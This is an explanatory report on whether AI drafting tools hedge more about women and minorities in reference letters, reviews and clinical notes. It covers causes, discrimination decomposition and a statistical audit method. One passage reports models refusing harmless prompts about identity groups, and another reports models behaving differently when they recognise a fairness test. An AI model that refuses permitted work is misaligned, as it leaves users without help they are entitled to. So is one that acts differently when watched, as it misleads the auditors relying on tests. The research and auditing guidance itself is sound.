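Evidence from other kinds of writing suggests that a manager's notes strongly affect the AI's draft. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a model wrote career essays from either a neutral prompt or one with a biased instruction about gender. With the biased prompt, 74% of the essays recommended an occupation stereotypical for the person's gender, compared with 35% with the neutral prompt. Among the essays about women written with the biased prompt, 93.5% recommended a stereotypically female occupation and none recommended a stereotypically male one. This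 result shows that a model can follow a bias in its prompt, but not that it would preserve every hedge, because a manager's "probably" is much subtler than an explicit instruction.

A difference in the notes can also be accidental. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes test prompts whose wording varied with race and gender. In a military recruiting scenario, the version about a 20-year-old Black woman included the phrase "while young, has great potential", but the version about a White woman left out "while young". A model that wrote more cautiously about the Black woman might have been repeating the reservation in the prompt, not reacting to her race.

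Readers can raise doubts of their own, whatever the document contains. *Why so Few, Still?* describes psychologists who made more doubtful comments about a CV when it had a woman's name, although the CV was otherwise the same.

### Possible causes inside the model

If a model hedges more about one group when the notes are identical, the likely causes are imitation of human writing, details the model invents, and training that makes it cautious about some groups. The evidence for all three comes from studies of occupations, hiring decisions and refusals, so applying it to hedging is conjecture.

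The simplest explanation is that models imitate the text they learn from. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of human text, and it could pick up any tendency in that text to write more doubtfully about women. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) traced biases through the training of OLMo 3, a model whose developers have released versions from successive stages. Pretraining accounted for much of what the paper calls "deep" bias, which changed little afterwards, so some biases do seem to come from the original text.

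It is unclear whether hedging about women is one of them. Real reference letters and personnel files are confidential, so models have probably seen few of them and may have learned these genres mainly from templates and published advice. Those templates may not contain the hedges that professors add to letters about particular students. Mao and colleagues' tests of ChatGPT don't support the imitation explanation either, although they were too small to rule out a modest gap.

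Invented detail matters most when the notes are thin. Wan and colleagues argue that models without enough context fall back on gender stereotypes. But with the neutral prompt in *Contaminated Collaboration*, the model described women and men in much the same assertive, stereotypically masculine way, so thin notes don't always lead to gendered detail. When they do, the result may be faint praise rather than hedging, because a model usually states its inventions with confidence. For example, it might write that Emily is "always willing to help" but credit Greg with an achievement.

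Post-training teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. It can also make the model respond more strongly to a person's group, though developers often expect it to reduce bias. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found only small demographic effects in models that had only been pretrained and much larger ones after instruction training. The trained models favored women and Black candidates and penalized disabled candidates. If hedging followed the same pattern, evaluations of disabled candidates would contain the most of it.

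The same study found that models gave marginalized candidates more credit for a given qualification but penalized them more when evidence of productivity was missing. A model might therefore describe a woman with a strong record confidently but describe a woman with a thin record more tentatively than a man with a similar record, which a test that used only strong records would miss.

Post-training also affects how models describe people. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had successive versions of OLMo 3 write stories about invented people with a given occupation and education. When the prompt stated a gender, post-training made the stories about men more varied in meaning. The increase for women was smaller after the first stage and not significant after the later ones. Less varied stories could mean more generic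 praise of women, but Gadhia and colleagues did not measure praise or doubt.

Some models are also too cautious when a prompt mentions a group. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that models applied safety rules to harmless prompts about prominent identity groups. In one example, a version of Llama 3 refused to answer because its response might seem discriminatory. *DART* (2026) attributes such behavior to a broad habit of avoidance that demographic terms trigger regardless of context. Hedging could be a milder form of the same avoidance.

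But caution could also lead a model to express less doubt. A model trained to avoid offending people might leave out criticism, as Tan and colleagues' results on essay feedback suggest.

Names had weaker effects than explicit labels in those tests, but other indirect cues can have stronger effects. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study in which models showed little prejudice when the prompt stated a person's race but substantial prejudice when the text was in African American English. The effect was strongest in models trained on human feedback. This could matter for ambient scribes, which work from a patient's own words, but nobody appears to have tested whether dialect changes the doubt in a clinical note.

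To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after post-training, as *Sima AIunty* (2026), an audit of caste bias in AI matchmaking, recommends. They could give each released version of OLMo 3 the same notes under different names and count the hedges. Imitation would be the likelier cause if the gap were already present after pretraining, and post-training would be if the gap appeared only later.

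### Direct and systemic discrimination

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, distinguish two ways equally qualified people can end up with different outcomes. In direct discrimination, a decision-maker treats people with the same documents differently. In systemic discrimination, earlier decisions by other people give equally qualified candidates different documents, and the decision-maker acts on those documents. For the promotion panel, unequal doubt from the notes, the model or the edits is systemic. A panel that takes the same hedge more seriously in Emily's review than in Greg's discriminates directly.

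Total discrimination is the sum of the two:

total discrimination = average direct discrimination + systemic discrimination

For men and women with equal merit, it can be calculated from three average ratings:

total = (men with men's documents) − (women with women's documents)

direct = (men with men's documents) − (women with men's documents)

systemic = (women with men's documents) − (women with women's documents)

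Adding the last two lines cancels the ratings for women with men's documents. A standard name-swap test of a recruiter measures only the direct part because it keeps the documents the same.

In a hypothetical example from the paper, a nurse records each patient's family history of cancer, and a physician reads the file and decides whether to recommend screening. The nurse uses more serious language for White patients than for Black patients with the same history. The physician partly compensates by recommending screening slightly more often for Black patients than for White patients with identical files. An economist who changed only the patient's race on finished files would conclude that the physician discriminates against White patients. An economist who changed the patient's race before the nurse wrote the file would find that the process as a whole disadvantages Black patients.

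The result also depends on what counts as equal merit. Suppose a manager rarely works with the women on a team and honestly hedges when evaluating them. If equal merit means that the manager has equally strong evidence about everyone, those hedges are warranted and don't count as discrimination. They do count if equal merit means equal ability, because the manager's choice of whom to work with is why the evidence about the women is weaker.

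### An experiment with AI-written letters

Bohren and colleagues applied this method to reference letters. They gave a language model identical résumés with male or female names and had it write a letter for each. They recruited 296 hiring managers who had filled science and technology jobs. Each manager read about four fictitious candidates, rated how likely they would be to advance each one, and estimated an hourly wage. The researchers used these ratings to match the managers with real applicants, which gave the managers a reason to answer honestly.

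The applications came in three sets: men with letters written for men, women with those same letters but with the names and pronouns changed, and women with letters written for women. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning a gap in men's favor. The direct gaps are calculated as the total gaps minus the published systemic gaps.

| Component | Likelihood of advancing | Wage |
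|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.286 | 0.314 |
| Direct | 0.020 | −0.113 |
| Systemic | 0.266 | 0.427 |

The total gaps between men and women were statistically significant, but the direct gaps were not. Managers treated men and women with the same letter about equally, so nearly all of the disadvantage came from the letters. The published version of *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025, *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*) also reports that differences in letter language can lead to systemic discrimination.

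The experiment does not show that hedging caused the gap. In the paper's examples, Matthew "independently spearheaded projects" while Emily "reliably developed and maintained" software. Neither phrase contains a hedge, though some managers might read "reliably" as faint praise. Scores for language about ability, leadership, agency and standout talent explained almost none of the gap, so something else in the letters must have mattered, and doubt is only one of many possibilities.

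Some of the differences between the men's and women's letters may have been accidental. A fourth set of applications, with a second batch of letters for men, would have made the result more convincing by showing how much men's letters differ from one batch to the next.

### Letters for economists

In *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?*, Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025) analyzed nearly 9,000 human-written reference letters for about 2,900 economists who applied to a British research university between 2017 and 2021. They used software to search the final paragraph of each letter for words about ability and words about hard work. About 25% of the letters mainly stressed ability, and women were 3.55 percentage points less likely than men to receive one of these. Women were also 2.3 points more likely to receive a letter that stressed hard work. The gap in ability letters was almost the same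 after adjusting for factors such as publications and research field.

The researchers then ran two experiments, one with about 1,000 academic economists and one with 959 referees and 959 recruiters from an online panel. Each referee chose one of three positive letters for a man or a woman. One letter stressed ability, one stressed hard work and one stressed neither. Recruiters saw all three letters and chose the most persuasive. Most chose the ability letter, and slightly more did so when the candidate was a woman.

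Overall, referees did not choose significantly different letters for women and men, but differences appeared when the researchers grouped the referees by their views on gender. The table shows the estimated gaps in hiring in percentage points, where negative numbers mean a disadvantage for women.

| Referees | Total | Direct | Systemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics, all | +1.12 | +3.13 | −2.01 |
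| Academics with uninformed views | −4.65 | +2.79 | −7.44 |
| Academics with informed views | +7.63 | +3.40 | +4.23 |
| Online, all | +1.34 | +0.38 | +0.96 |
| Online, stereotyped views | −5.21 | +0.99 | −6.19 |
| Online, other views | +4.13 | +0.10 | +4.03 |

When referees had uninformed or stereotyped views, they chose ability letters less often for women, which left women at a net disadvantage of about 5 points. Hochleitner and colleagues conclude that recruiters favored women over men with identical letters but failed to correct for the referees' unequal choice of letters.

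The 5-point figure should be read with caution. In a revised version of the paper, Hochleitner and colleagues acknowledge that they had not planned the division by gender views when they registered the experiments. Also, for academics, "uninformed" meant being unfamiliar with recent research on gender in academia, which is a crude measure of prejudice.

The men and women in these estimates also didn't compete for the same job. Each recruiter saw letters for candidates of only one gender and had to choose one, so recruiters could not choose more women than men overall. The direct gap is positive because recruiters preferred ability letters more strongly for women, and referees often chose that type. A separate question in the academic experiment provides better evidence that recruiters favored women. Recruiters rated their likelihood of interviewing women about half a point higher than men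 on a 0-to-10 scale, whatever the letter. The estimates in the table leave out this general preference. If it carried over to real hiring, it could offset some or all of the 5-point disadvantage.

Good intentions may explain some of the referees' choices. Among academic referees, 71% correctly believed that the ability letter would work best for a man, but only 66% believed this for a woman. After the researchers accounted for these beliefs, the gender differences in letter choice were no longer significant. A professor who mistakenly believes that a different letter would work better for a woman might ask a chatbot to stress her hard work in order to help her.

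### Whether readers can correct for unequal doubt

Readers could in principle correct for a known bias. If a panel knew that a model added one hedge to every review of a woman, it could ignore one hedge in each. Bohren and colleagues point out that readers can't do this when documents contain less information about one group. Vague praise is therefore harder to correct for than a predictable hedge, because the panel can't recover the missing facts.

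People who know about a bias may still not fully correct for it. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, includes a laboratory experiment in which "recommenders" judged workers from a performance score. The researchers had randomly assigned the workers to groups and biased the score by group. "Evaluators" then judged the same workers from the recommenders' assessments. Recommenders and evaluators both knew about the bias and earned more for accurate judgments. The recommenders corrected for only part of the bias, and the evaluators made no significant further correction.

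The researchers suggest the evaluators assumed no bias remained in the recommenders' assessments. A promotion panel might similarly assume that a manager has already removed any bias from an AI draft. But the experiment used numerical scores and artificial groups, so it is only an analogy for hedges in a personnel file.

### How much extra doubt costs

The figures from Madera and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what unequal doubt costs women. The gap between letters for women and letters for men was 5 percentage points for hedging and 4 for negativity. Multiplying each gap by the penalty in their experiment, in points on a 7-point scale, gives the average cost:

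hedging: 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.018

negativity: 0.04 × 0.89 = 0.036

total: about 0.05 points

Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2, so the drop in ratings is about 0.04 standard deviations. This is less than a sixth of the systemic gap in the likelihood of advancing that Bohren and colleagues found with AI-written letters. The two studies used different letters and readers, but the difference in size suggests that doubt raisers may be only a small part of how letters disadvantage women.

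Even the direction of this estimate is uncertain. The calculation assumes that a doubtful sentence hurts men and women equally, but the average penalties in the experiment were larger for the man, a difference that could be noise. With separate penalties for each gender, the average man would lose 0.22 points to doubt and the average woman 0.10, even though men receive fewer doubt raisers.

If the estimate of 0.04 is right, the harm falls on relatively few women. For every 100 letters, about five more women than men receive a hedge and about four more receive a negative remark. Those who receive an extra negative remark lose about 0.7 standard deviations, which could easily decide a close ranking.

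A small average difference also matters more when few people are selected. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve and an employer interviews everyone above a cutoff that 5% of men reach. If women's ratings average 0.04 standard deviations lower, about 4.6% of equally qualified women reach it, a rate 8% lower than men's. With a cutoff that half of men reach, the women's rate would be only 3% lower.

Repeated evaluations can compound the loss. If a company had five rounds of promotion, half of the remaining men met the cutoff in each round, and the same penalty applied to women independently each time, about 15% fewer women than men would pass all five. In real careers, the penalty may not repeat this way, because a strong record can lead later reviewers to ignore an early hedge.

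Bohren and colleagues' other field experiment, which sent fictitious applications to automotive firms, shows how an early disadvantage can grow. Among applicants without experience, those with distinctively White names were 13 percentage points more likely to receive a callback than those with distinctively Black names. Having one previous job raised the callback rate by 10 points. Early rejections would therefore leave Black applicants with less experience, and the researchers estimated that this gap in experience accounted for about half of the total discrimination in the next round of hiring. A rejection harms an applicant far more than a hedge does, but a hedge that leads to a rejection could have the same later effects.

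If many referees use the same model, a small bias could become harder to escape. Human referees have different habits, so a candidate with one hesitant referee may have two enthusiastic ones. If all three draft their letters with the same biased model, the bias could appear in every letter, and applying to another employer would not help. Across 100,000 equally qualified women facing the 5% cutoff, a penalty of 0.04 standard deviations would mean about 400 fewer interviews. No study appears to have measured this effect for hedging, and it would arise only if the model hedged more about women. A model that hedged equally about everyone could instead reduce the gap that human referees create, provided they didn't reintroduce it through their notes or edits.

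## How to audit AI drafts for unequal doubt

A hospital, employer or lender can test its own drafting tool by giving it the same notes under different names and measuring which group's drafts express more doubt. The test has six steps:

1. Collect realistic notes of the kind the tool receives.
2. Make versions of each set of notes that differ only in name and pronouns.
3. Generate several drafts from each version, plus extra drafts from one version as a repeat baseline.
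4. Hide the names and score every draft for doubt.
5. For each set of notes, subtract one group's score from the other's, keep the sign, and average the results.
6. Compare the average with the repeat baseline and with a margin chosen in advance.

No published audit appears to have applied all six steps to hedging, but researchers have used each of them in related tests, mostly of hiring scores and medical decisions.

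### Preparing the notes

Old files with the identifying details removed make better test material than invented ones. They should include sparse and mixed records as well as strong ones. If a manager wrote "probably ready to lead", the phrase should stay in both versions of the file.

Changing only a person's name can leave other details that contradict it. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) adapted 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. They replaced each applicant's name, title, pronouns and college, and removed clues such as a mention of a husband or wife. They also asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and the answers usually matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. This check is worth copying, because a test can't reveal bias against a group if the model doesn't connect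 the name with that group.

Changing a patient's gender doesn't work when the medical details are sex-specific, so *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, excluded cases involving pregnancy or conditions such as prostate and ovarian complaints. It also separated the effect of gender from the effect of the name by changing one at a time. One version of a case turned a 59-year-old woman called Keisha into a man called Keisha, and another kept her a woman but renamed her Aaliyah, a name also common among Black women.

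### Choosing names

A name can signal class and nationality as well as race. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, asked 4,026 people in the United States about 600 full names. Respondents were about 20 percentage points less likely to assume that a person was a citizen if the name was Hispanic than if it was White. They also expected people with Black or Hispanic names to have less education and lower incomes. If a tool hedges more about Lakisha than about Emily, it may be responding to presumed class. Lakisha gets the hedged review either way, but anyone trying to fix the tool needs to know the cause. The ratings are public, so an auditor can choose names that people associate with similar incomes and education.

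Names also suggest age. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had small models choose which of two names better fitted a sentence. The order of the two names influenced the choices most, followed by gender, age, popularity and race. However, choosing a name is very different from drafting a review.

Models may also process some names differently from others. They split text into units called tokens, and "Emily" might be one token while "Emilee" is two. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked common names against the vocabularies of 12 models. At least one vocabulary had a single token for 47% of the names associated with White people, but only 18% of those associated with Black people. Within the same racial and gender group, single-token and split names also led to different internal signals about qualities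 such as competence and trustworthiness. It is unclear whether this affects drafts, and Bhetwal and colleagues found that the number of tokens made little difference to their models' choices. Matching names on how common they are is a simple precaution.

Using many names is the best protection against the quirks of any one name. Gaebler and colleagues drew from 20 first and last name pairs for each combination of race and gender. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents' decisions, used only five per combination but recalculated its results with each name left out in turn. If a gap disappears when the auditor drops "Emily", the tool was probably responding to that name and not to gender. Keeping the surname the same for men and women, as *AgentFairBench* did where possible, prevents surname differences from distorting a gender comparison.

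Testing more names won't show how a tool responds to other signals of race or gender. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, varied how users revealed their race when they asked for advice. Three separate lists of names changed the models' answers in almost the same way (a correlation of about 0.99). The changes caused by African American English correlated only about 0.49 with those caused by other signals, and some gaps between Black and White users reversed depending on the signal. An audit should therefore use the signals that the tool receives in practice. A tool that drafts reference letters mainly receives a name, an HR system may receive a recorded race, and an ambient scribe receives the patient's speech.

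### Generating the drafts

The auditor should use the same model version, instructions and settings as in live use, and start a new session for each draft. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the model's temperature to make drafts more alike, because doing so changes the behavior being tested and can even make the results noisier.

Each request should concern one person and not mention fairness, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) showed five current models the same application under four names, side by side. The models ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards what such requests were for, they described 89% of them as tests of fairness or bias. That fell to 2% when the applications also differed in quality.

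The repeat baseline comes from running one version twice, as Du and colleagues did with student essays, but it doesn't show how the model reacts to trivial changes in a prompt. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues found that swapping a patient's gender changed a model's answer to 14.9% of medical exam questions, while rewording one sentence changed 14.1%. In another of their tests, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the repeat baseline, but only 2 of those 14 also exceeded the effect of rewording.

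Those comparisons counted changes in either direction. Averaging signed differences largely cancels out the random effects of wording, but not a consistent effect of one name. A second baseline should therefore swap names within a group, such as Greg for Brad. If that swap changes the hedging rate as much as swapping Greg for Emily does, the auditor has no evidence of a gender gap.

### Scoring the drafts

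Before scoring, the auditor should replace each name with "the candidate" or "the patient", change the pronouns to "they" and shuffle the drafts, so that the scorers can't tell which group a draft describes. There are three ways to score, and a careful audit will use at least two.

Checking drafts against a word list takes little effort and gives the same result every time, but, as with reference letters, it counts some stock phrases as hedges and misses faint praise.

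Trained coders can recognize faint praise and tell what a hedge refers to, but they are slow and may interpret the same sentence differently. At least two people should code a shared sample independently and report how often they agree.

A model judge can apply the coders' instructions to thousands of drafts, provided it follows them. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) tests whether models follow label definitions by changing which definition goes with which label. An auditor could do the same by swapping the definitions of "hedge" and "booster" in a few trial prompts. If the judge still labels "might" a hedge, it is relying on prior associations instead of the definitions in the prompt, so it may also ignore finer points in the instructions.

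People should check the judge's work too. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) replaces one human coder at a time with a model and tests whether agreement stays within a margin based on the human coders' own variation. Judges can also change between versions, a problem *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examines. To compare this year's drafts with last year's, the auditor should rescore both with the same judge.

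A scorer's mistakes matter most when their rate differs by group. Suppose drafts about women and drafts about men both contain 1.5 hedges per 100 words. A scorer that finds 80% of the hedges in each set will report 1.2 for both, which is too low but equal. If it finds 90% in the drafts about women and 80% in the drafts about men, it will report 1.35 and 1.2, a gap that doesn't exist. The people checking the scorer should therefore calculate its error rates separately for each group.

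Scorers also need a rule for deciding what a hedge concerns. They can delete the hedge and check what becomes more certain. If it is the person's ability, record or honesty, the hedge counts as doubt about the person. These invented sentences show how the rule works.

| Sentence | What the hedge concerns | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| "She may be ready to lead a team." | Her ability | Doubt about the person |
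| "He apparently takes his pills." | His account | Doubt about the person |
| "She joined in about 2021." | A date | Exclude |
| "The pain is possibly from a kidney stone." | A diagnosis | Separate total |
| "You may contact me by email." | Nothing uncertain | Exclude |

Hedges about a diagnosis and evidentials each need their own total, because neither necessarily expresses doubt about the person.

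Boosters also need a separate rate, because a draft with two hedges and two boosters would have a net score of zero, the same as a plain draft, but would read very differently. To measure omissions, the auditor can list the facts in each set of notes, including weaknesses, and record which ones each draft leaves out.

To check for faint praise, coders can read two masked drafts and choose the one that makes them more willing to promote the person, with ties allowed. The order should be random. In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, models ranked the first candidate listed 0.11 places higher on average, and people may also favor the draft they read first.

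### Calculating the gap

The calculation starts with the hedging rate of each draft:

hedging rate = 100 × (number of hedges) / (number of words)

For each set of notes, the auditor averages the rates of all drafts about group A, does the same for group B, and subtracts:

*D* = (average rate for group B) − (average rate for group A)

With *n* sets of notes, the result and its uncertainty are:

mean signed difference = (sum of all *D*) / *n*

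standard error = (standard deviation of *D*) / √*n*

95% confidence interval = mean signed difference ± 1.96 × standard error

Miller gives these formulas for comparing two models on the same questions, and here they compare two versions of the same notes. With fewer than about 50 sets of notes, the multiplier should be slightly higher than 1.96 (2.03 for 36 sets).

Keeping the sign is essential, because absolute differences would suggest a disparity even in an unbiased model, as in Veldanda's study. A signed average can also reveal small biases that other measures nearly miss. Yang and colleagues asked a model whether each of several thousand biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender altered its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did. But the signed measure showed a clear shift away from "professor" when a man's biography was changed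 to a woman's.

### Two invented audits

Suppose two employers test their review-writing tools with one draft per version, plus a second draft of the "Greg" version as a repeat baseline. All figures in the table are invented, and rates are hedges per 100 words.

| | First employer | Second employer |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of notes | 36 | 400 |
| Greg, first run | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Greg, second run | 1.52 | 1.33 |
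| Emily | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Emily minus Greg's first run | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation of *D* | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Standard error | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Gap that chance often produces | up to 0.39 either way | up to 0.12 either way |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.09 to 0.69 | 0.08 to 0.32 |

With only 36 sets of notes, the first employer's gap of 0.30 is well within the range that chance produces. Emily's drafts contain 23% more hedges than Greg's, but Greg's second run contains 17% more than his first, with nothing changed between the runs.

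The second employer's gap is smaller but is much stronger evidence, because it is well outside the range expected from chance and the two runs about Greg barely differ. If the audit used many names, the employer can conclude that the tool hedges more about women. The gap amounts to about 0.6 extra hedges in a 300-word review.

The repeat baseline should average close to zero. If it is reliably above or below zero, something else changed, such as a vendor updating the tool between runs. Generating all versions in random order on the same days spreads any such change equally across them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses two samples from the same model as a null test for similar reasons.

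### How many pairs an audit needs

Statistical power is the chance that an audit detects a gap that really exists. Auditors usually aim for 80%. With the usual 5% significance level, the required number of pairs is roughly:

*n* = (2.8 / *d*)²

*d* is the mean signed difference divided by the standard deviation of *D*. The last column is *d* multiplied by the invented standard deviation of 1.2, which gives the mean difference in hedges.

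| Effect size (*d*) | Pairs needed | Gap in hedges per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | about 30 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | about 200 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | about 785 | 0.12 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the work. This is why Mao and colleagues' 30 prompts could have missed a modest difference.

A *d* calculated from pairs differs from one calculated from separate documents. As *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) points out, a model that shifts every case by the same small amount gets a large paired *d*. A tool that added 0.05 hedges per 100 words to nearly every draft about women would have a very large paired *d*, although few readers would notice the extra hedges. An audit should therefore always report the gap in hedges per 100 words as well.

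Generating several drafts per version reduces the number of notes required. Miller's formula, with *K* drafts for each version, is:

*n* = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²ₐ/*K* + σ²ᵦ/*K*) / δ²

The auditor wants to detect a gap of δ. The two σ² terms measure how much drafts vary when the prompt stays the same, and ω² measures how much the true gap varies between sets of notes. Suppose δ is 0.2 hedges, ω² is 0.16 and each σ² is 0.64.

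| Drafts per version | Sets of notes | Total drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 283 | 566 |
| 5 | 82 | 820 |
| 20 | 44 | 1,760 |

Drafts usually cost a few cents each, but preparing realistic notes takes staff time, so about five drafts per version is a sensible compromise in this example. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the variation between repeated answers to the same question usually exceeds the variation between questions, which suggests that averaging will help in most audits.

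Drafts from the same notes are not independent, so the auditor must average their results before calculating the standard error. Counting 82 sets of notes with five drafts each as 410 separate pairs would make the result look more precise than it is. Treating several sets of notes by the same manager as independent can cause a similar error. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

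### Correcting for many comparisons

An audit that measures hedges, boosters, omissions and faint praise for four pairs of groups makes 16 comparisons. If the tool is unbiased and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%.

The simplest protection against false alarms is to choose one main comparison, such as hedges about women versus hedges about men, before generating any drafts. The auditor can use one of two standard corrections for the other comparisons. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm, while the Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings.

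Suppose the three smallest of the 16 p-values are 0.002, 0.005 and 0.02, and the others are all above 0.05. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/16 (0.0031), the next with 0.05/15 (0.0033), and so on, stopping at the first failure. Only 0.002 passes. Benjamini-Hochberg compares the three with 1/16, 2/16 and 3/16 of 0.05, so 0.002 and 0.005 both pass. Holm's method suits a public accusation of bias, and Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for problems to investigate further. Either correction must cover every comparison the auditor made. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, includes them all automatically, so a user can't correct only the results they want to report.

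### When an audit finds no gap

The first employer's result is not significant, but that doesn't show the tool is fair, because the true gap could be as large as 0.69. If a nonsignificant result were enough to call a tool fair, an employer could pass almost any tool by testing it on very few notes.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends first setting the smallest difference that would matter, then testing whether the data rule out a difference that large or larger. The tool passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. The interval is 90% because the method uses two tests at the 5% level, one for each direction. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) argues for the same approach in regulatory audits because it makes the company demonstrate compliance.

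With an invented margin of 0.15 hedges per 100 words, the two audits and a third one turn out as follows.

| Invented audit | Gap | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer, 36 sets | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.63 | Inconclusive |
| Second employer, 400 sets | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 | Fails: the tool hedges more about women, perhaps by more than the margin |
| Third employer, 400 sets | 0.02 | −0.08 to 0.12 | Passes: any gap is smaller than the margin |

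The third employer was slightly lucky to pass. With 400 sets, an employer with no true gap would pass only about 61% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 550 sets.

The auditor must set the margin before seeing the results, to avoid choosing one that the tool happens to meet. The margin should also reflect what matters to readers. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain patients, who begin to feel "slightly better" after a change of 9 mm on a 100 mm scale. Nobody has established a comparable figure for hedges. An employer could use the gap in Madera and colleagues' human-written letters, which was one extra doubt raiser for every seven letters. In 300-word drafts, that is about 0.05 per 100 words. Ruling out a gap that small would take about 4,900 sets of notes with one draft per version, or 1,400 with five drafts per version.

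Vohra and Ravikiran's audit is a good model of careful reporting. They made 40,726 requests for judgments about fictional job applicants, borrowers and patients, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. They had also set a margin of 0.067 ranking places, the penalty reported in an earlier study. They could rule out a penalty that large for hiring. For lending and triage, they could rule out only penalties of at least 0.132 and 0.232 places, respectively, so they did not claim that lending and triage judgments were free of bias.

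They also planted known disparities to see whether the method could detect them. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, though the smaller estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. An auditor can run the same test on hedging by adding "appears to" to a random fifth of Emily's drafts before scoring. If the analysis misses the added hedges, its failure to find a natural gap is weak evidence that none exists.

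### Large differences that cancel out

A tool can pass an audit of group averages and still treat individuals inconsistently. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) generated nearly a million résumé summaries with four models, changing only the applicant's name. Average length and tone were almost identical for all eight racial and gender groups. But in three of the models, large changes in how subjective or agentic the summary sounded were more common after a name swap than after a repeat run with the same name, although no group consistently gained or lost.

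An auditor can find the difference in certainty language that only 5% of repeat pairs exceed, then calculate the share of name-swapped pairs that exceed it. A share well above 5% means that changing the name makes the drafts vary more than repetition alone does, even if the average gap is zero.

Nghiem and colleagues found that in 72% to 88% of the cases where swapping the name caused a large change, repeating the same name also did, so the name was often not the main problem. An employer could therefore draft each review twice and have a person check any review whose two drafts disagree, without knowing anyone's race or gender. The study did not count hedges, so its percentages may not apply to them.

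### Checks on live documents

A name-swap test covers the tool but not the people who edit its drafts. To include them, an organization can save each AI draft with the final version and compare the hedging rates:

gap in final documents = gap in AI drafts + gap added by edits

Suppose AI drafts average 1.5 hedges per 100 words for women and 1.4 for men, and the edited versions average 1.9 and 1.5. The final gap is 0.4, of which 0.1 came from the drafts and 0.3 from the edits, so replacing the AI tool would leave most of it. Audits should compare rates instead of counts, and documents edited by the same manager or doctor, because text length and medical specialty both affected the results of the Irvine hedging study.

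Real documents don't contain the same facts about everyone, so some of the remaining gap may be warranted. To check, reviewers can rate the evidence in the file for a sample of claims with the names and hedges removed. A project record or a manager's direct observation would count as strong evidence, and secondhand praise as weak. The auditor then compares how often hedges appear in the final documents for claims with equally strong evidence. The figures in this table are invented.

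| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with strong evidence | 400 | 600 |
| Share of these hedged | 10% | 5% |
| Claims with weak evidence | 200 | 100 |
| Share of these hedged | 60% | 60% |
| Share of all claims hedged | 27% | 13% |

The overall gap is about 14 percentage points. If the documents had hedged women's claims at the men's rates, 23% of them would contain a hedge. Weaker evidence therefore explains about 10 of the 14 points, and unequal doubt explains the other 3 or so. (The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

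The organization should remove the hedges from well-supported claims about women and find out why its files contain weaker evidence about women than about men. Reviewers should also look for claims with weak evidence and no hedge. If most of those are about men, men are getting more credit than the evidence supports, and removing hedges from women's reviews would only extend that error to women.

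## What reduces unequal doubt, and what it costs

No published study appears to show that any remedy makes AI drafts hedge equally about different groups. Hiding names and pronouns stops a model from reacting to them, but it doesn't remove doubt that comes from the notes or the editor. Instructions to be fair made no significant difference in the one test that scored hedges. Software that detects biased wording can work well in the hospital department that supplied its training data but much less well elsewhere. Asking writers to give a reason for each doubt would address more of the problem than any of these, but nobody appears to have tested it.

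### Hiding names and pronouns

A drafting tool can replace "Emily" with "the candidate" and "she" with "they" before sending the notes to the model, then restore the name and pronouns in the finished draft. This gives a stronger guarantee than any audit could, because if the notes on Emily and Greg are identical after masking, the model receives the same prompt for both and only chance can make their drafts differ.

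Real notes are rarely identical after masking, and many contain other clues to gender, such as a women's college, a husband or a men's rugby team. A tool can mask these too, but some of them help the reader. Maternity leave, for example, explains a gap in a work record. If the tool deletes the leave and keeps the gap, the model might express more doubt about the person than if the notes had included the reason. Replacing "maternity leave" with "approved leave" would avoid this.

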